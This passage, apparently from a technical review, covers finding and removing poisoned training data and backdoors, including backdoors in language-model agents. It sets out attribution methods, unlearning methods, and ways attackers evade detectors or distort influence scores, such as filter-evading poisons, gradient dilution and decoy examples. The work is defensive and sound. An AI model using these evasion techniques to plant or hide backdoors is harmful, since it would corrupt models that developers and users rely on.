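Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took Coalson and colleagues 145 hours on one graphics processor. Using a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours. At the same speeds, 260 billion tokens would take about 37,700 processor-hours with the first method or 1,950 with the second, and a company that can pretrain a large model could manage the second. But the small model must also have learned the behavior. That seems plausible for the gibberish backdoor, which needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size tested, but less so for the agent backdoor, which was much weaker in small models.

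Newer and more accurate methods generally cover less data. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid inverting the Hessian by averaging over many models close to the trained one. They report limits of 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. A corpus of 260 billion tokens is 5,200 times that token limit.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2 in their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for attribution. They retrained the model 400 times and measured how well each method's scores predicted the results.

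| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | A new training run that saves its intermediate states |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | Several checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | Final model |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | Final model |

TrackStar scales best to large corpora but was the least accurate of the four, partly because it compresses the gradients. With MAGIC, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining. For a single incident, Bergson can score each document against a known query as it reads the corpus and keep only the score, so the developer doesn't need an index of compressed gradients. Bergson still has to compute a gradient for every document, which takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once.

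### Text search, filters and records of origin

A developer who knows the trigger should start by searching the corpus for it. Every poison in the gibberish attack contains the trigger phrase, so an exact text search would find them all without computing gradients. Searching for "anthropic" would be much less useful against the ordinary trigger, because many clean documents contain the word. But the poisons all contain the same harmful command, so a developer who sees the agent run it can search for the attacker's web address instead.

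Text search fails when the poisoned documents share no distinctive string. Hu and colleagues cite an attack whose trigger never appears in the training data. Comments that favor one company over another have no trigger at all, and searching for the companies' names would return far too many clean pages. Attribution is more useful in these cases. Text search could first narrow the corpus to pages that mention either company, and attribution could then rank only those pages by influence.

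Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, is unlikely to help much. Hu and colleagues wrote their declarations on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so the documents share a rule but little wording. When Graf and colleagues simulated adding poisoned comments to web pages, removing duplicate documents did not change how many of the comments got through.

The other standard filters did remove most of the comments. About 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section. On those pages, 72% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the language and quality filters. Together, these rates give a poison aimed at a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisons. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The filters also rejected nearly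 93% of pages with their original comments, so the poisons caused few of the rejections.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims.

Restricting the corpus to trusted sources would be safer but would leave very little text. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dropping comment sections when converting pages to text would be less drastic and would block the commenting attack, but it would also discard a lot of ordinary discussion.

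Once a developer has found one poisoned document, records of where and when each document was collected can help find others. If the poisoned document came from a site that the attacker controls, the developer can remove everything else from that site. The records help less when the attacker posts poisoned text in comments, because the comments appear on unrelated sites and a page's address doesn't identify who commented on it.

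Hu and colleagues conclude that monitoring an agent's commands before they run is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. Monitoring can also help find the poisoned documents, because a blocked command gives the developer a prompt containing the trigger to trace and a web address to look for in the corpus.

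## How attackers can hide poisons or make clean data look guilty

Most poisons tested so far came from attacks that weren't designed to fool an attribution score. A real attacker can read the same papers as the developer, and might design poisons that score low or raise the scores of harmless examples so that the developer inspects or deletes the wrong data.

### Who can distort the scores

What an attacker can do depends largely on their role in training.

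| Attacker | Can change | May know | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Their own examples | Anything from the model's answers to the full training set | A low score for a poison, or a high score for other data |
| Model trainer | The model's parameters | Everything | A high score for a chosen example, or scores that nobody can trust |
| Participant in distributed training | The updates they send | The shared model and perhaps the scoring rule | More credit for their own contribution |

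Some proposals would use attribution scores to pay people for their data, and the studies of score inflation described here mostly assume that attackers want this money. Someone planting poisons may have no reason to want a high score, so applying these studies to poison detection takes some guesswork.

### Poisons that look ordinary

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove unusual training examples, such as those with a high loss or those far from their nearest neighbors. None of the existing attacks it tried got past the filters, but three new attacks designed to evade them did. Adding 3% poisoned examples raised a linear classifier's test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

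The new attacks place poisons close together so that they make one another look normal. They also exploit the fact that a poison can have a low loss under the model it has corrupted. None of the five filters used attribution, but self-influence would probably miss these poisons too, because of the low-loss penalty and the group effect.

Limiting how much any one example can affect the model is not a reliable defense either. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make the attack more harmful, because the model is then less able to fit the few poisons separately from the rest of the data.

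Their attacker had access to the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would have. The attack also raised the overall error rate, which a developer would notice in ordinary testing. The result is still a reason for caution about the tests in earlier sections, because a filter that stops every attack designed without it in mind may fail to stop any attack designed to evade it.

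Influence functions can also underestimate the effect of a poison that acts alone. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a classifier that tells trucks from automobiles, added one mislabeled test image to its training set, and retrained. Ordinary influence functions underestimated how much this poison changed the model's output for the image, while rescaled ones came much closer. A ranking by ordinary influence functions might still catch the poison, because an example can rank first even if its score is too low. The underestimate matters most to a developer who flags examples only when the predicted effect exceeds a fixed amount.

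Attackers can also use attribution. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose small edits to 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These edits raised the share of trials in which the model predicted the attacker's chosen class from 10% to 37%.

### Pushing chosen examples up the ranking

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who retrains regularly on mostly the same data. For each validation input, the developer pays the contributors of the highest-scoring training examples. The attacker contributes real examples with changes too small to notice.

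They tested two attacks on image classification and text generation. The Shadow Attack requires knowledge of the kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains. It exploits the fact that a score rises when an example's gradient aligns with those of typical validation inputs. The Outlier Attack needs only the previous model's answers to queries, and exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to rank outliers highly. The Shadow Attack raised the attacker's share of the payments to between 200% and 456% of its normal level, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. (The paper's abstract can be read as giving the size of the increase instead, which would make the effect larger.)

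Suppose a contributor's harmless examples would normally fill 10 of the top 100 places in a ranking. At the Outlier Attack's rates, they would fill between 18 and 64. In a search for poisons, such decoys could push the real poisons too far down the ranking to be inspected. But the attacks raised scores over a broad set of validation inputs, whereas tracing starts from an affected input. None of the studies described here tested decoys against tracing.

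Framing another contributor should be harder than inflating one's own scores, because the attacker can't edit that contributor's examples. Wang and colleagues did not test framing, but their results mean that a high score is poor evidence of guilt. The examples that rose to the top were real data with invisible changes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them from poisons or from an honest contributor's unusual data.

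The Outlier Attack makes the previous model's loss on the contributed examples as high as possible, so a developer who has kept that model may be able to detect the attack by comparing the typical loss on each contributor's new data. An honest contributor who supplies a new kind of data would also stand out, so this check can only suggest which contributors to investigate.

### When the model's trainer is the attacker

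A developer may receive influence scores from the company that trained the model. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that the company can distort these scores without changing the data or the formula. Influence scores depend on the model's parameters, and many parameter settings give similar accuracy, so the company can look for one that gives a chosen example a high score.

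They tested this on linear classifiers that used features from a pretrained image network. For each dataset, they picked 50 training examples at random and tried to make each one the most influential example in the training set.

| Dataset | Honest model's accuracy | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success | Accuracy lost at best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
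| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen example more weight in training was never enough to move it to first place, so the attack does more than train the model harder on that example.

Yadav and colleagues prove that some examples have influence scores that no choice of model can change. For instance, in a logistic regression without an intercept, an example whose features are all zero has a gradient of zero whatever the parameters, so its influence is also zero. But the theorem only establishes that such examples exist, so it doesn't justify assuming that the scores of ordinary examples are safe from manipulation.

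Making the scores unreliable in general takes even less effort. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number changes its predicted probabilities but not its predicted classes, so accuracy stays the same. Take two correctly classified examples with logits of 1 and 2 for their true class. Their residuals are 0.27 and 0.12, a ratio of about 2. If the trainer multiplies the weights by 5, the residuals become 0.0067 and 0.000045, a ratio of nearly 150. In tests on tabular data, this kind of scaling distorted the scores enough to shift a fairness measure by up to 16% in models that relied on them.

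A trainer who makes up the scores is easier to catch. In two-class logistic regression, every gradient is a multiple of the example's features. A table of influence scores, with a row for each training example and a column for each test input, therefore can't have a rank higher than the number of features. An auditor can check this without the training data by supplying slightly more test inputs than there are features. Random numbers would fail the check, but a careful forger could invent a table that passes.

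The best protection is for the developer to train a model on the data and compute the scores independently. If that takes too much computation, a developer with the training data can at least check whether the average training gradient, including any regularization, is close to zero, as the influence formula assumes. A manipulated model will often fail this check, but so will an unmanipulated one whose training stopped early.

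### Distributed training

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning with ten participants. Its main score is a Shapley value, which averages how much a participant's update improves the shared model when added to different combinations of the others' updates. This score measures general usefulness and is not an influence function.

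The attacker was the participant with the lowest score. It added a few synthetic examples of classes that were rare or missing in its own data, choosing them so that its updates resembled normal training progress. This exploits how the score rewards anyone who fills a gap. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the attacker rose from last place to between second and seventh. A standard filter that removes unusual updates caught it in at most 2% of rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

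The attack also changed honest participants' scores, lowering most of them. If the coordinator excludes the lowest scorer, it could therefore exclude an honest participant. Of the results in this section, this comes closest to making clean data look bad.

It is less clear that the attacker's new score was wrong. The synthetic examples came from a generator trained on the same kind of images as the task, so they may have been useful. The change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.1, depending on the dataset and network. Where accuracy rose, the attacker may have deserved some of the extra credit. UTrace and the method of Jia and colleagues try to assign blame for a particular wrong prediction, and the experiment also doesn't show whether a participant could escape that blame.

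### How defenses did against informed attackers

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows how it scores examples, which layer it uses and how it sets its cut-off. The attacker tries to make the gradients of poisoned examples look more like clean ones by adding ordinary text to the prompts and keeping part of the correct answer before the malicious text. They tested two strengths of this "gradient dilution" on four datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. GradSentry still found every poison, and the backdoor never worked after filtering. On WebQA, only about 57% of the flagged examples were poisons, similar to the share without dilution.

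This attacker knew a lot but used little of it. The attacker added text by a fixed recipe, whereas Koh and colleagues' attackers optimized their poisons subject to passing the filters. The attacker also kept the same malicious addition to the answer, so if GradSentry partly measures answer length, as seems possible, diluting the poisons didn't remove that signal. The 100% recall is therefore good evidence that GradSentry detects poisons made with this recipe, but weak evidence that it would detect those of an attacker who adjusts them until they pass.

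Thota and Nilizadeh tried four strategies against their defense for summarization models: poisons with only moderate influence, poisons that mix two kinds of harm, poisons meant to obscure the gradient signal, and poisons spread across training batches. They measured recovery, the share of poisoned examples whose bad behavior no longer appeared after they applied the defense. Recovery fell from an average of 85.3% to between 78% and 82%. Because recovery depends on both finding the poisons and undoing their effect, the drop doesn't show how many more poisons escaped detection. The drop could also be small because the less influential poisons did less harm to begin with.

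They suggest that developers without trusted data build a clean validation set from the training examples with the lowest influence. This fallback would be easier to attack. Backdoor poisons can have low influence because the model fits them so well, so an attacker could get poisons into the set that the developer uses to judge the rest of the data.

GAS compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths, so an attacker can't evade it just by keeping a poison's loss low. The attacker could still lower the poison's score by adding a lot of unrelated material to it. Suppose the poison's gradient has a part of length 0.1 in the same direction as the affected input's gradient and an unrelated part of length 1. The cosine similarity is then about 0.1. If the method compresses gradients to 1,000 numbers, unrelated examples will have cosines of around 0.03 in size by chance, so the poison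 still stands out somewhat. If the shared part were only 0.03 long, the poison's cosine would be too close to those chance values to stand out.

### Must an effective poison leave a trace?

The summarization defense rests on the claim that poisons designed to be effective must have unusually high influence. One version of this claim is true by definition for the whole set of poisons. If an attack works because of them, removing them all and retraining must change the model's behavior. But detectors usually score examples one at a time, and each poison can score close to zero even when the set has a large effect.

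The exact version of TracIn handles copies better, because the contributions of all the training examples add up to the total fall in loss. Suppose the loss on an affected input, paired with the attacker's answer, falls from 5.0 to 0.1 during training, and the poisons account for all of it. They then share a total of 4.9. If the scores of clean examples vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the number of poisons determines whether any of them stands out:

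| Poisons among 50,000 examples | Average score | Multiple of the clean standard deviation | Chance that 100 random examples include a poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.098 | 9.8 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.0098 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | Almost 100% |

An attacker can hide each poison from the ranking by using many weak ones, but a small random sample is then more likely to contain one. Random inspection therefore complements attribution, as long as the inspector can recognize a poison. The total score of 5,000 poisons is still about seven times the standard deviation for a random group of that size, but to detect the poisons this way, the developer would need to know which examples to group together.

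Poisons can be easier to group when they share wording or features, and diversity makes them harder to group. For example, the gradients of Hu and colleagues' varied declarations probably agree on the part that teaches the rule and differ in most other respects. A search that starts from an affected input looks for that shared part, but without such an input it may find only the differences.

TracIn may not attribute even the total of 4.9 entirely to the poisons. Early poisons can change what the model later learns from clean examples, and TracIn then attributes part of the fall in loss to those clean examples. The developer may also miss a backdoor poison because it has no visible effect on clean validation inputs, or because it has most of its effect between two saved checkpoints. Thota and Nilizadeh report in their summary that 87–89% of the poisons were among the 20% of examples with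 the highest influence, though some of their results for individual attacks are lower. At least one poison in ten was therefore outside that group, even though the attacks worked.

### Checks a developer can run

Using several estimators helps most when they rely on different properties. The Outlier Attack raises the loss, which tends to lengthen gradients, so its examples should rank lower under GAS, which ignores gradient length, than under TracIn. A well-fitted poison should rank higher under GAS instead. Examples that the two methods rank very differently are worth inspecting.

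When combining rankings from several detectors, flagging every example that any detector flags is better for deciding what to inspect, while requiring all of them to agree is safer before accusing a contributor. Suppose three detectors each flag 90% of poisons and 1% of clean examples, and their mistakes are independent. Accepting a flag from any detector catches 99.9% of the poisons but also flags about 3% of the clean data. Requiring all three to agree catches 73% of the poisons and flags almost no clean data. If the attacker completely evades one detector, accepting any flag still catches 99% of the poisons, but requiring agreement catches none. Real detectors share weaknesses, however, and Koh and colleagues' attacks evaded several filters at once.

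Repeating the scoring with several random seeds exposes examples that rank highly only because of one training run. If the developer does the training, it also removes any manipulation that depends on one set of parameters. It is less likely to stop the Shadow Attack, which uses several imitation models and so doesn't depend on a single run. Keeping the validation set secret wouldn't stop that attack, since Wang and colleagues' attackers never had access to the real one.

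Retraining is the strongest check because it measures the effect of removing the suspected examples instead of estimating it. The developer removes them, retrains with a few seeds and tests the attack again. As a control, they repeat this with an equal number of random examples from the same classes. If the attack success rate falls from 95% to 5% without the suspected examples but stays near 95% in the control, the suspected examples almost certainly include many of the poisons. Some may still be clean, which the developer can test by putting part of the set back and retraining.

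Rose and colleagues found that leaving out one contributor's data can wrongly clear that contributor if someone else supplied copies of the same poisons. A developer with enough trusted data can instead train on that data plus one contributor's examples. If two contributors each supply 50 of the 100 identical poisons in the earlier example, the output is 0 with the trusted data alone and 0.905 with either contributor's data added, so the test identifies both sources. The contributors may still be innocent, since either could have unknowingly collected the poisons from the web.

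## Repairing the model: relabeling, retraining and corrective unlearning

Flagging bad examples doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The developer can correct or delete the examples and retrain, or edit the trained model directly. The best choice depends largely on how much of the bad data the search missed and how many clean examples it flagged by mistake.

### Correcting labels or deleting examples

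Correcting an ordinary label error is usually better than deleting the example, because the input is still useful, especially in a small class. Someone has to check each correction, though, because relabeling a clean example by mistake adds a new error, whereas deleting it loses only that example. Clean-label poisons already have the right label, so the developer has to delete them or replace them with unaltered copies.

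Relabeling may also help against backdoors that use wrong labels. In the earlier example with 100 identical poisons, the trigger produced an output of 0.95, and the system acted on anything above 0.5. Correcting a poison's label to 0 gives the model an example of the trigger with the right answer. If $k$ poisons remain and the developer has relabeled $m$, the output is $k/(k+m+5.26)$.

| Poisons found | Output after deleting them | Output after relabeling them |
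|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.905 | 0.475 |
| 80 | 0.792 | 0.190 |
| 90 | 0.655 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Relabeling half of the poisons disables this backdoor, but deleting 90% of them does not. Relabeling might help less in a real network, which could memorize the remaining poisons separately. Li, Zhao and colleagues' conditional backdoor fits this pattern, since harmless examples with the trigger seemed to counteract the poisons left in the data. None of the unlearning studies described here tested relabeling.

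### Why retraining can restore a backdoor

Most research on machine unlearning concerns privacy. When people ask a company to delete their data, the company knows exactly which examples to remove. Retraining without those examples is therefore the standard, and faster methods are meant to approximate its result.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, explain why this standard fails when a developer has found only part of the bad data. The missed poisons remain in the training set, so the new model learns the attack again. They define corrective unlearning as removing the effect of all the bad data when the developer knows only some of it. They measure success by accuracy on the kinds of input the bad data affected and, separately, on all other inputs.

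They tested two kinds of bad data on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One was a patch backdoor in 500 training images (1% of the set), all relabeled as class zero. The other was class confusion. On CIFAR-10, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which changed 10% of the training set. They then gave each unlearning method random subsets of the altered images, ranging from 10% to 100% of them.

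With the backdoor, retraining did not help when the developer knew less than 80% of the poisoned examples, and even knowing 80% was not enough to remove the attack. The trend was similar when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned. With class confusion, retraining helped steadily more as the developer knew a larger share of the manipulated examples.

The difference probably comes from the correct examples that remain. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 cats, 2,500 of which were labeled as dogs. If the developer finds and removes 80% of the mislabeled cats, 2,500 correctly labeled cats remain alongside 500 mislabeled ones, so the network can still learn what a cat is. In the backdoor data, no image shows the trigger with a correct label (apart from any that already belonged to class zero), so nothing counteracts the poisoned examples the developer missed.

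### Ways to edit a trained model

The main editing methods treat the flagged examples and the rest of the data differently:

| Method | Flagged examples | Rest of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Continued fine-tuning | Leaves them out | Trains further on it |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the model's loss on them | Often uses a clean sample to decide when to stop |
| SCRUB | Moves the outputs away from the original model's | Keeps the outputs close to the original model's and trains on the labels |
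| Bad Teacher | Trains the model to copy an untrained network | Trains the model to copy the original |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | Finds the parameters most important to them | Uses it to judge which parameters to protect |

Continued fine-tuning relies on networks' tendency to forget what they are no longer trained on. It takes less computation than retraining but has the same weakness, because any poisoned examples that detection missed are still in the training data and keep reinforcing the attack.

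Gradient ascent reverses the direction of ordinary training. With a step size $\alpha$ and a batch $B$ of flagged examples, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\sum_{z\in B}\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If the model fits the poisoned examples closely, the low-loss penalty makes the first steps small. As the loss on these examples rises, their gradients grow, and the steps can become large enough to damage the rest of the model. The usual loss also has no upper limit, so the developer needs a rule for stopping.

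Raising the loss on a wrong label teaches the model the right one only when there are two classes. This may explain why SCRUB, which also pushes the model away from its old answers, did well on a two-class set of lymph-node scans even when Goel and colleagues gave it few of the poisoned examples. It did poorly against the backdoor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Bad Teacher has a similar problem because it makes the model copy an untrained network, so the model's answers become random instead of correct.

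SSD changes parameters without further training. It measures a parameter's importance to a set of examples by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter. Let $F_i$ be the importance of parameter $i$ to the training data and $F_i^{\text{bad}}$ its importance to the flagged examples. If $F_i^{\text{bad}}$ is more than $\alpha$ times $F_i$ (here $\alpha$ is a threshold), SSD multiplies the parameter by

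$$\beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i}{F_i^{\text{bad}}},\,1\right),$$

where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the change. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 1. A parameter that is 50 times as important to the flagged examples as to the training data shrinks to 2% of its value, while one that is three times as important stays the same.

The missed poisons also count toward $F_i$ and so help protect the trigger. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) argue that this effect is small because $F_i$ is an average over the whole training set, which is mostly clean. SSD also does not retrain on the missed poisons.

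### Removing a backdoor with a tenth of the poisons

In Goel and colleagues' tests, SSD restored accuracy on images with the trigger when given only 10% of the poisoned examples. But it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did not reduce class confusion.

The network appears to store a backdoor in a few parameters but spread class confusion over many. In the backdoor test, some parameters were about 800 times as important to the poisoned examples as to the other data, while in the class-confusion test no parameter's ratio reached 200. Shrinking a few parameters can break the link between a patch and a label, but no small group of parameters accounts for the confusion between cats and dogs.

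*Potion* tries to reduce the damage to accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that SSD often shrinks the wrong parameters because $F_i$ is close to zero for many parameters, where a small error can make the ratio very large. They instead measure importance by how strongly a parameter affects the length of the model's output vector. An earlier version used the squared length, whose gradient is the gradient of the length multiplied by twice the length. Squaring therefore gives extra weight to examples with large outputs and produces more extreme importance values.

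They also change how the developer chooses the strength of the edit. Their search measures accuracy on the known poisons against the attacker's label, and uses the fall in that accuracy as a guide to the edit's effect on the unknown ones. It then adds a margin in case the unknown poisons need a stronger edit.

The table gives averages over both datasets, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned and anywhere from one to all of the poisoned examples known.

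| Method | Triggered images restored to the correct class | Accuracy lost on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 40.68% | Not given |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| *Potion* | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

The averages combine easy and hard cases. Retraining should work when the developer has identified every poisoned example, so it must do worse than 40.68% on average in the other cases. SSD sometimes lost as much as 20 points of accuracy, so its average loss is a poor guide to the result of a single repair.

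### When the flagged set is mostly clean

Goel and colleagues assumed that every flagged example was bad, but attribution methods often flag many more clean examples than poisoned ones. Li, Li and colleagues therefore applied five unlearning methods to the sets flagged by Δ-Influence, which flags examples whose influence drops consistently.

Retraining and continued fine-tuning removed the attacks with little loss of accuracy. On the larger Imagenette photographs, fine-tuning kept clearly more accuracy than retraining. SCRUB and SSD also removed the attacks but lost more accuracy, and Bad Teacher failed to remove them.

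Leaving a clean image out of fine-tuning usually does little harm, because other images in its class provide much the same information. SCRUB, however, trains the model away from that image's correct label, and SSD may shrink parameters that the whole class needs. On CIFAR-100 with the frequency trigger, about 97% of the flagged images were clean, so SCRUB would have trained the model away from the correct label for most of them.

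Running SCRUB on the even less precise sets flagged by spectral signatures, activation clustering or plain EK-FAC removed the backdoor, but the resulting networks performed like untrained classifiers.

This ranking seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, who found that SSD beat retraining on a backdoor, but the two studies gave the methods different inputs. Goel and colleagues supplied a random subset of the poisons and no clean images, while Δ-Influence had flagged nearly all the poisons along with many clean images. SSD is therefore worth trying when a developer has a few confirmed poisons and can't find the rest. Retraining or fine-tuning is better when the search has found almost all the poisons but also flagged clean data.

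### Which poisons matter in Witches' Brew

According to Li, Li and colleagues, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues found in 2024 that existing unlearning methods could not remove the effects of Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack with a single target, even when given every poisoned example. Only retraining without any of the poisoned examples worked.

Their own results were much more favorable, which they call surprising. They retrained once after removing the examples that Δ-Influence had flagged, and once after removing only the poisons it had missed.

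| Dataset | Removed before retraining | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flagged set, with 19.4% of the poisons | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | The other 80.6% of the poisons | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Flagged set, with 62.4% of the poisons | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | The other 37.6% of the poisons | 100% | 72.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack still worked after 403 of the 500 poisons were removed. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining 97 account for nearly all of the attack.

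The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the two removals differed in how much clean data they took out. The flagged set for CIFAR-10 had a precision of 3.3%, with 97 poisons and about 2,800 clean images, while the other removal took out only poisons. Δ-Influence flags images that seem to support the wrong answer on the chosen test image, so deleting the 2,800 clean ones might have helped change that answer. Removing only the 97 poisons in one run and only the 2,800 clean images in another would separate the two effects.

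Even so, the test is a good reason not to judge a search only by the share of poisons it finds, because a random 19.4% of the poisons would probably not include the same 97.

### How many patch poisons must a developer find?

Li, Li and colleagues also say that the patch backdoor is relatively easy to remove and that a developer can do so without finding every poison, whereas removing the frequency trigger requires finding nearly all of them. The patch result seems very different from Goel and colleagues' result that finding 80% of the poisons was not enough.

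Their successful repairs are consistent with it, though. Δ-Influence left about 5 patch poisons in the CIFAR-10 data and 11 in the CIFAR-100 data. In Goel and colleagues' main test, finding 80% of the poisons still left 100 in the data. Both results could be right if the backdoor stops working somewhere between 11 and 100 remaining poisons.

The patch may have been weaker in Li, Li and colleagues' tests, since on CIFAR-100 it needed 350 poisoned images instead of the usual 125. Removing about two-thirds of them should therefore have weakened the attack. But Goel and colleagues poisoned as few as 100 images and still found that retraining worked only when nearly all of them were known. The two studies used different patches and mostly different networks, so they don't support a general rule.

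A developer could measure this directly by planting a similar backdoor, then retraining with 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 of its poisoned examples left in the training set. The results would apply only to that trigger and network.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, including retraining, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Every method received the full set of poisoned images. Most removed a patch backdoor while keeping high accuracy on clean images, but five did not. Two of those five, FCS and NIU, were among the most effective methods against swapped labels when 2,500 images were affected. A method's success at correcting label errors is therefore weak evidence that it can remove a backdoor, even when the developer has found all the bad data.

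Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report better results with partial knowledge. Their method, RELOAD, works in three stages:

1. Take one gradient-ascent step on the flagged examples. RELOAD can calculate their total gradient by subtracting the gradient for the rest of the data from a saved gradient for the full training set, so it doesn't need to keep the flagged examples.
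2. Reset the parameters for which the flagged examples' gradient is small compared with the full training set's.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rest of the data.

With 100 poisons on CIFAR-10, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images even when given only ten of the poisons. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but took much more computation. That result is also odd, because Bad Teacher failed in both earlier comparisons.

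RELOAD's success is hard to explain. Its last stage trains on data that still contains 90 poisons, which is how fine-tuning and retraining usually bring a backdoor back. RELOAD and SSD also choose parameters by nearly opposite rules. SSD shrinks those with unusually large gradients on the flagged examples, while RELOAD resets those with small gradients, on the theory that training has already fitted them to the bad data. SSD also averages squared gradients, so gradients of opposite sign don't cancel as they can in RELOAD. Before relying on RELOAD, a developer should test it on a planted backdoor with more than 100 poisons.

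Thota and Nilizadeh repaired the poisoned summarization models with at most 50 steps of gradient ascent, using a step size of $10^{-5}$. Every ten steps, they measured ROUGE, a score for word overlap with reference summaries, on 500 clean documents. If the score fell below 95% of its original value, they restored an earlier version of the model.

With 10% of the data poisoned, ascent had an average recovery of 85.3%, compared with 100% for retraining. Ascent lowered ROUGE by only 0.004. It took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, but both also require a 14-minute influence calculation to find the poisons, which brings the full repair to 28 minutes with ascent and 32 with retraining. For these models, retraining seems well worth the extra four minutes. Ascent makes more sense for the larger language models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours.

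The 100% recovery from retraining is surprising, because the influence step had missed some of the poisons. Perhaps the clean summaries counteracted the poisons that remained, much as the correctly labeled cats did in the class-confusion test. Or the retraining baseline may have had the full list of poisons.

### Checking that the repair worked

The main test of a repair is the attack success rate on fresh inputs that contain the trigger, meaning inputs that were not used to trace the poisons or tune the repair. If the attack fails on all 300 fresh inputs chosen at random, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 1%. That limit applies only to inputs of the same kind, so the developer should also try the trigger in other positions and wordings.

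When measuring the attack success rate, the developer should leave out test images that belong to the attacker's target class. In *MUBox*, even the model retrained without any poisoned examples had an attack success rate of about 10%, because 10% of the test images belonged to the target class and the model classified them correctly.

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the repair worked, because the model may have replaced the attacker's answer with another wrong one. The developer should also measure how often the model answers correctly when the trigger is present. A high attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is still there, either. One *MUBox* method destroyed the classifier by making it predict the target class for almost every input, which gave an attack success rate near 100% and a clean accuracy of only 10%.

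Accuracy on clean inputs, broken down by class, shows how much the repair has harmed the model's performance. For a model that writes text, the developer also needs to measure more than the usual quality score. Thota and Nilizadeh found that poisoned summarization models copied more from the source document. Summaries from clean models scored 0.59–0.71 for similarity to the source, compared with 0.77–0.90 for poisoned models and 0.62–0.74 for repaired ones.

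Choosing the settings for an edit is harder because the developer doesn't know all the poisons. Goel and colleagues gave equal weight to validation accuracy and to the share of known poisons whose predicted class changed. Schoepf and colleagues point out that both measures can mislead. The known poisons may not represent the rest, and if the validation data contains poisons, a successful repair will look like a loss of accuracy.

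An attack such as Witches' Brew has only one target, so there are no new triggered inputs to test. The developer can instead retrain with several random seeds and check the prediction on that target each time.

If the attack still works after retraining, the developer should trace it again with the new model instead of moving further down the old list. In the example with 100 identical poisons, once 90 have been removed, removing another lowers the output about 50 times as much as removing the first one did, so an influence function is much more likely to find the last ten.

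Another round of tracing is also useful after a successful edit, because the training set still contains the poisons the developer missed. The edited model no longer predicts their labels, so their loss should now be high, and an ordinary search for label errors may find them. Suppose 450 poisons remain among 50,000 images, and an edit as good as *Potion*'s average changes the model's prediction on 94% of them, or about 420. Suppose the edit also makes the model misclassify 1.4% of the images, or about 700, of which perhaps 70 have the attacker's target label. Most of the newly misclassified images with that label would then be poisons. None of these studies tested this, and it wouldn't work for clean-label poisons. Until the developer removes the remaining poisons, further training on the old data could bring the backdoor back.
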